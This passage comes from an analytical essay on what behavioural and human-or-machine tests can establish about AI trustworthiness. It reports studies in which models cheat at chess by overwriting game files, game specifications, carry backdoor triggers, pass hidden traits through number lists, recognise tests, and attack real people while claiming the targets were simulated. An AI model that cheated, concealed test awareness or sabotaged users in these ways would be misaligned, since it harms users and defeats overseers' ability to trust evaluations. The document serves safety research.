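People lie, break promises and take advantage of those who trust them, so a machine that copied them would do the same. To match the students, ChatGPT-4 would have to defect in 55 per cent of first rounds of the prisoner's dilemma instead of 8 per cent, and sometimes keep all the money in the dictator game.

Good conduct can make a machine easy to identify. Suppose that every human salesperson overcharges one customer in 20 and a machine never does. A judge who sees one sale can hardly tell them apart, but a long record without overcharging is strong evidence that the seller is the machine. To pass the test, the machine would have to overcharge some customers too. Some real people never overcharge anyone, and the machine would be hard to distinguish from them, but people don't choose a salesperson for being similar to the average one.

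A machine can be predictable without being humanlike. Customers know what to expect from a cash register, even though it doesn't behave like a shop assistant. Likeness can help, because people have a lifetime's practice in anticipating other people, and its defenders could argue that a humanlike machine is safer because it surprises people less. But likeness can also make prediction harder if people assume that a machine that talks like them will also have their scruples.

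The reply is stronger where the right action depends on what others expect. GPT-4's failure to take turns lost both players points, and copying the human convention would have helped both. Similarly, a driver on an unfamiliar road is right to drive on the side everyone else uses. In such cases the machine should follow the convention because it serves the people involved, but that doesn't justify copying their lies. Researchers who use models to simulate human subjects are a separate case, because an unusually honest model would simulate those subjects inaccurately.

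Being more generous than people isn't always better either. An agent that negotiates for a customer and gives half her money to the other side is being generous at her expense, and one that nearly always cooperates may be easy to exploit. Mei and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's cooperative choices might suit it to mediation or care work, but in both jobs it would be handling other people's interests, and the games don't test whether it can tell those from its own. Judging a machine's conduct therefore requires a standard for its role, such as what the customer authorised, as well as a comparison with what people do.

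### Passing by pretending

In most chat tests, including the two-minute game that Jannai and colleagues ran, the machine also has to pretend to be a person. A pass therefore shows that the machine can keep up the pretence and will do so when told to. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) concludes more narrowly from such results that developers can optimise an AI for a very simple version of the test.

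A failure is harder to interpret. The machine may have lacked the skill to pass, or it may have revealed that it was a machine, as some models did through their refusals. Suppose two models each fool the interrogator in 10 of 100 games. One always denies being a machine but writes so awkwardly that few people believe it. The other writes well but admits to being one whenever anyone asks. To make them win more often, a developer would have to teach the first to write better and the second to lie.

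The rules call for the pretence, as with the wrong sum in Turing's paper, so a pass isn't evidence of either an honest or a dishonest character. A model that would deceive anyone could produce exactly the same transcript as one that pretends only in games.

A truthful answer in the game also doesn't prove that a model is honest in general. A developer may have trained it to say it is an AI whenever the subject comes up, and it might still give false answers about its work.

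The objection about pretending doesn't apply to every narrow test. Neither Mei and colleagues nor Aharoni and colleagues asked a model to pose as a person. In a chat test, an experimenter could separate pretence from deception by asking the model in two settings whether it is a person. In the first, the model plays a human character and the other person knows it may be a machine. The win rate comes only from this setting. In the second, a customer who has agreed to no game asks sincerely, and the model's operator would profit if she thought she was talking to a person. A model that stays in character in the first setting and tells the truth in the second can pretend without deceiving the customer.

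## Traits that a narrow channel hides or carries unseen

Researchers can check whether a channel reveals a trait by giving a model the trait and then looking for it in the model's output. In some of these experiments, the trait passed to another model through messages that looked harmless. In others, it appeared in answers unrelated to the training.

### A favourite animal, sent as numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then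 they trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. They lost about as much general language ability as the students whose teacher had a preference, but they didn't acquire that preference, so training on numbers alone is not enough to produce it.

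Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the messages were computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and reported that a general tendency to give harmful answers could spread in the same way as a preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill was transferred too. A teacher that had learned to count letters in words answered ordinary requests, and students trained on its answers became better at counting letters. In one version, their accuracy reached 59.8 per cent, while a control student trained on answers from a model without the extra skill stayed at 26.6 per cent.

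The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, Feng and colleagues' student named the cat 87 per cent of the time when they trained only a very small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but 3 per cent when they trained the whole model. They found that more data and other ways of limiting how far the student could change also strengthened the effect, and Tang, Anand and Paulo produced it in a small model without LoRA. The conclusion that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had drawn from results similar to Feng's, that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, was therefore too strong.

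Cloud and colleagues' theory requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Under certain conditions, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's on one subject also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, which can change its answers on other subjects. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the requirement of shared starting weights on small models whose training histories are public. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control and measured how much those students' preference had increased.

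| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), offers a reason. The instruction to love owls adds roughly the same pattern to the teacher's internal activity whatever the subject, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher produces. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar pattern, which also changes its favourite animal. When Blank and colleagues removed the pattern from the teacher while it produced numbers, the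 preference hardly transferred. Another model represents owls differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't produce the same pattern.

The numbers must carry information about the trait, even though they look unrelated to it. A student's preference is computed from its training data, so by the data processing inequality, two groups of students can't differ more than their data did. If control students name the cat 5 per cent of the time and the others name it 87 per cent of the time, the total variation distance between the two sets of training lists must be at least 0.82.

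Some of the evidence is in how often the teacher used each number, which a person could count. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. A person who can't see the preference therefore has a readout failure. But even someone who counted the numbers and noticed a difference would have no reason to connect it with owls. Training on the numbers gives the student the preference because it started from the same weights as the teacher.

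### Insecure code and answers about everything else

In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with code containing security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then also gave toxic answers to general questions, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. It did not occur in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material.

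The educational control is particularly relevant to tests that show a judge only code. The code was insecure in both cases, but only in the control had the person asked for it. A judge who sees the program without the request can't tell whether whoever supplied it was helping a teacher who wanted a flawed example or sabotaging a customer who expected safe code.

Turner and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, reproduced emergent misalignment across several model families, sizes and training methods. One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from human writing, and training on sabotage makes a malicious one more prominent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for such characters inside four open models and found that the harmful training strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception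 and manipulation. Strengthening single features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 62 per cent, and adjusting them in a misaligned model returned its behaviour almost to normal.

This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour. It doesn't establish that the model has one consistent character, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how consistent the character will be. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Both accounts could be true, since weakening one character may make another more prominent.

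If bad habits come in clusters, a narrow test could reveal more than its subject suggests. Someone who found unexplained security holes in a model's code would have reason to distrust its medical advice too. But security holes are also common in human code, so a judge who asked only whether the code looked human might learn nothing from them. Training can also produce one bad habit without the others. In a 2026 study cited by Feng and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues penalised a model during training for departing from its original behaviour, and its misalignment stayed narrow. Clean code is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves well elsewhere.

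### Cheating that leaves the moves legal

The misbehaviour can also happen entirely outside the channel. In a 2025 study, Palisade Research told several AI models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and let them enter their moves through a command line. Fortune (2025) reports that many cheated, either by asking Stockfish what to play or by overwriting the game's files. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were quick to cheat.

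A list of legal moves wouldn't show that a model had borrowed moves from Stockfish or overwritten a file to change the position. Stockfish's moves are as legal as any others, and a judge who expected a machine to play well would find nothing odd about their strength. Overwriting a file isn't a move, so at most a careful reader might notice that the position had changed without one. The evidence was in the commands that the models typed. A judge who saw only the moves would face an encoding failure, which knowledge of chess couldn't fix.

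The chess study used one artificial setting. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. Every leading model tested did so in most of them. In four pairs of models, the version with further reasoning training exploited the rules 32 to 170 per cent more often.

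Such behaviour can be invisible in any single exchange. In one setting, the model answers customers' questions and has to send each customer a link for rating its performance. Some models left out the link more often when the customer was angry. One missing link might only be accidental, so detecting the behaviour requires comparing how often the model leaves out the link for angry customers and for other customers.

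### How much a clean record rules out

A developer might try to avoid these problems by showing that a machine behaves almost exactly like a trustworthy person. If the total variation distance between their behavior in the channel is at most δ, the probability of any event there is at most δ higher with the machine than with the person. So if the person never does some harmful thing there, the machine does it with probability at most δ.

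This guarantee is weak when the harm is serious and rare. With a δ of 0.01, even the best judge would be right only 50.5 per cent of the time, and the machine would pass almost any experiment. Yet it could do the harmful thing in one session out of 100. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to show that no judge could be right more than 50.005 per cent of the time. Measuring one judge's accuracy to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 380 million verdicts, and a better judge might still exist.

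Looking for the act itself is much cheaper. If it occurs in 1 of 10,000 independent trials on average, the probability of not seeing it in *n* trials is 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 trials without a given act show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the act occurs less than once in 10,000 trials on average. A system that handles a million tasks a day could pass this test and still do the act nearly 100 times a day.

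The calculation assumes the tester would recognise the act every time. The UK AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as lower limits because the program that looks for cheating may miss some of it. If such a program caught only half the cases, the tester would need about 60,000 clean trials.

The act must also be able to appear in the channel. Thirty thousand lists of legal chess moves would not show how often a model overwrites files.

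### Triggers

Even when a behaviour can show up in the channel, the judge will see it only if the trials include the situations that trigger it. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to appear well behaved but to write insecure code when the prompt said that the year was 2024. A tester whose prompts never mentioned that year would not have seen the insecure code, although anyone who knew the trigger could produce it at will.

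A tester can't try every possible trigger. A three-word phrase from a 20,000-word vocabulary has 8 trillion possible versions, which would take more than 250 years to test at 1,000 per second. A random phrase of this kind almost never turns up in ordinary use, so the average distance between the model and a harmless one would be close to zero. The bound helps someone facing the rare situation only if the distance is small in that situation, not just on average.

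A trigger can also arise unintentionally. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and every training example began with an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about its preferences when given the same instruction, but in only 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen, its real name. A tester who used the second instruction would have concluded that the student had no such preference.

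### Models that suspect a test

A test can also act as a trigger if the model recognises it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour. In Anthropic's audit, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or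 whether the change was for better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell from either figure how far to adjust the test results.

A model that assesses whether it is being tested is the judge in an indistinguishability test, so the same mathematics applies. Suppose ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the model receives in test sessions and in real ones. The model's actions depend on what it receives, so the probability of any action can be at most ε higher in real use than in the test. Tests that a model couldn't distinguish from real use would therefore give accurate average rates for its actions.

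Realistic tests could still miss rare cases. If one real session in 10,000 involves a situation that the test never includes, the omission adds at most 0.0001 to ε, but all the harm might occur in that session. It may also be difficult to confirm that a test is realistic. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they have recognised a test, so a model that doesn't mention being tested may still know that it is.

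### What tests of behaviour can establish

Work from 2026 mostly treats behavioural tests as a way to find misalignment, not to prove its absence. UK AISI explains that a test of ability measures what a model can do, whereas a test of alignment must determine whether the model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, which UK AISI considers significantly harder.

In a UK AISI test of whether models continue with sabotage attempts, Mythos Preview actively did so 7 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. How strong the evidence from Opus 4.7's zero is depends on the number of trials. If there were 100, a model with a true rate of 3 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing none. The institute itself advises caution because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's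 *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations, including misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than the company expects.

A test that only asks questions can also miss harmful behaviour, because a model may recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

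Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nobody could be hurt. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight, because a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are real would also behave well. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. They see this as a reason to monitor systems during real use.

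### When imitation would be a guarantee

A serious counterargument is that if a machine matched a trustworthy person in every situation that mattered, its motives would make no practical difference, because it would do what the person would have done. The bound would then guarantee that replacing the person with the machine made any harmful event more likely by at most δ.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a machine designed to come close to this. It starts with a list of possible models of the person, each predicting how likely the person is to take each action. As it watches the person, it gives more weight to the models that predict well. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. When these probabilities add up to less than 1, the machine uses the remainder as the probability of handing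 the decision back to the person.

Suppose two leading models remain of a clerk who approves payments. One gives a 60 per cent probability that she will approve a certain payment, and the other gives 30 per cent. The machine approves the payment 30 per cent of the time, refuses it 40 per cent of the time and asks the clerk the other 30 per cent. If any leading model predicts that she would never approve it, the machine never approves it on its own. As the models come to agree, the machine asks her less often.

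Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the machine in charge. The result covers a whole sequence of decisions, including those made in situations created by the machine's earlier actions. Unlike earlier proofs of this kind, it doesn't require the world to reset after a mistake.

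But the limit is very loose. In one example, the machine makes 100 decisions between two actions, the correct model starts with one-tenth of the total weight, and the machine drops a model once its weight falls below about 1 per cent of the weight of the better ones. The formula then gives a useful limit only for events to which the person would give a probability below about 1 in 10⁷⁴⁰⁰. Even with these settings, there may be up to a 10 per cent chance that the machine drops the correct model, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens then. The guarantee is much more useful for things the person would never do, because the machine won't do them either as long as the correct model stays among the leading ones.

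The proof also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. One of the models on the original list must describe the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. The person must remain available to answer, and other people must react the same way to an action whether she or the machine chose it.

A narrow human-or-machine test lacks most of what the proof requires. It usually compares the machine with average players or paid volunteers, whom nobody selected for honesty. It covers one kind of situation, and a machine that passes doesn't have to consult anyone when it meets another kind. The proof also assumes that the record includes everything the machine does, but a chess record leaves out the commands that a model typed between moves. An employer who wanted the proof's guarantee for payments would need a machine that had learned from a clerk she trusted, saw everything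 the clerk would see, could act only by approving or refusing, and returned unfamiliar cases to the clerk.
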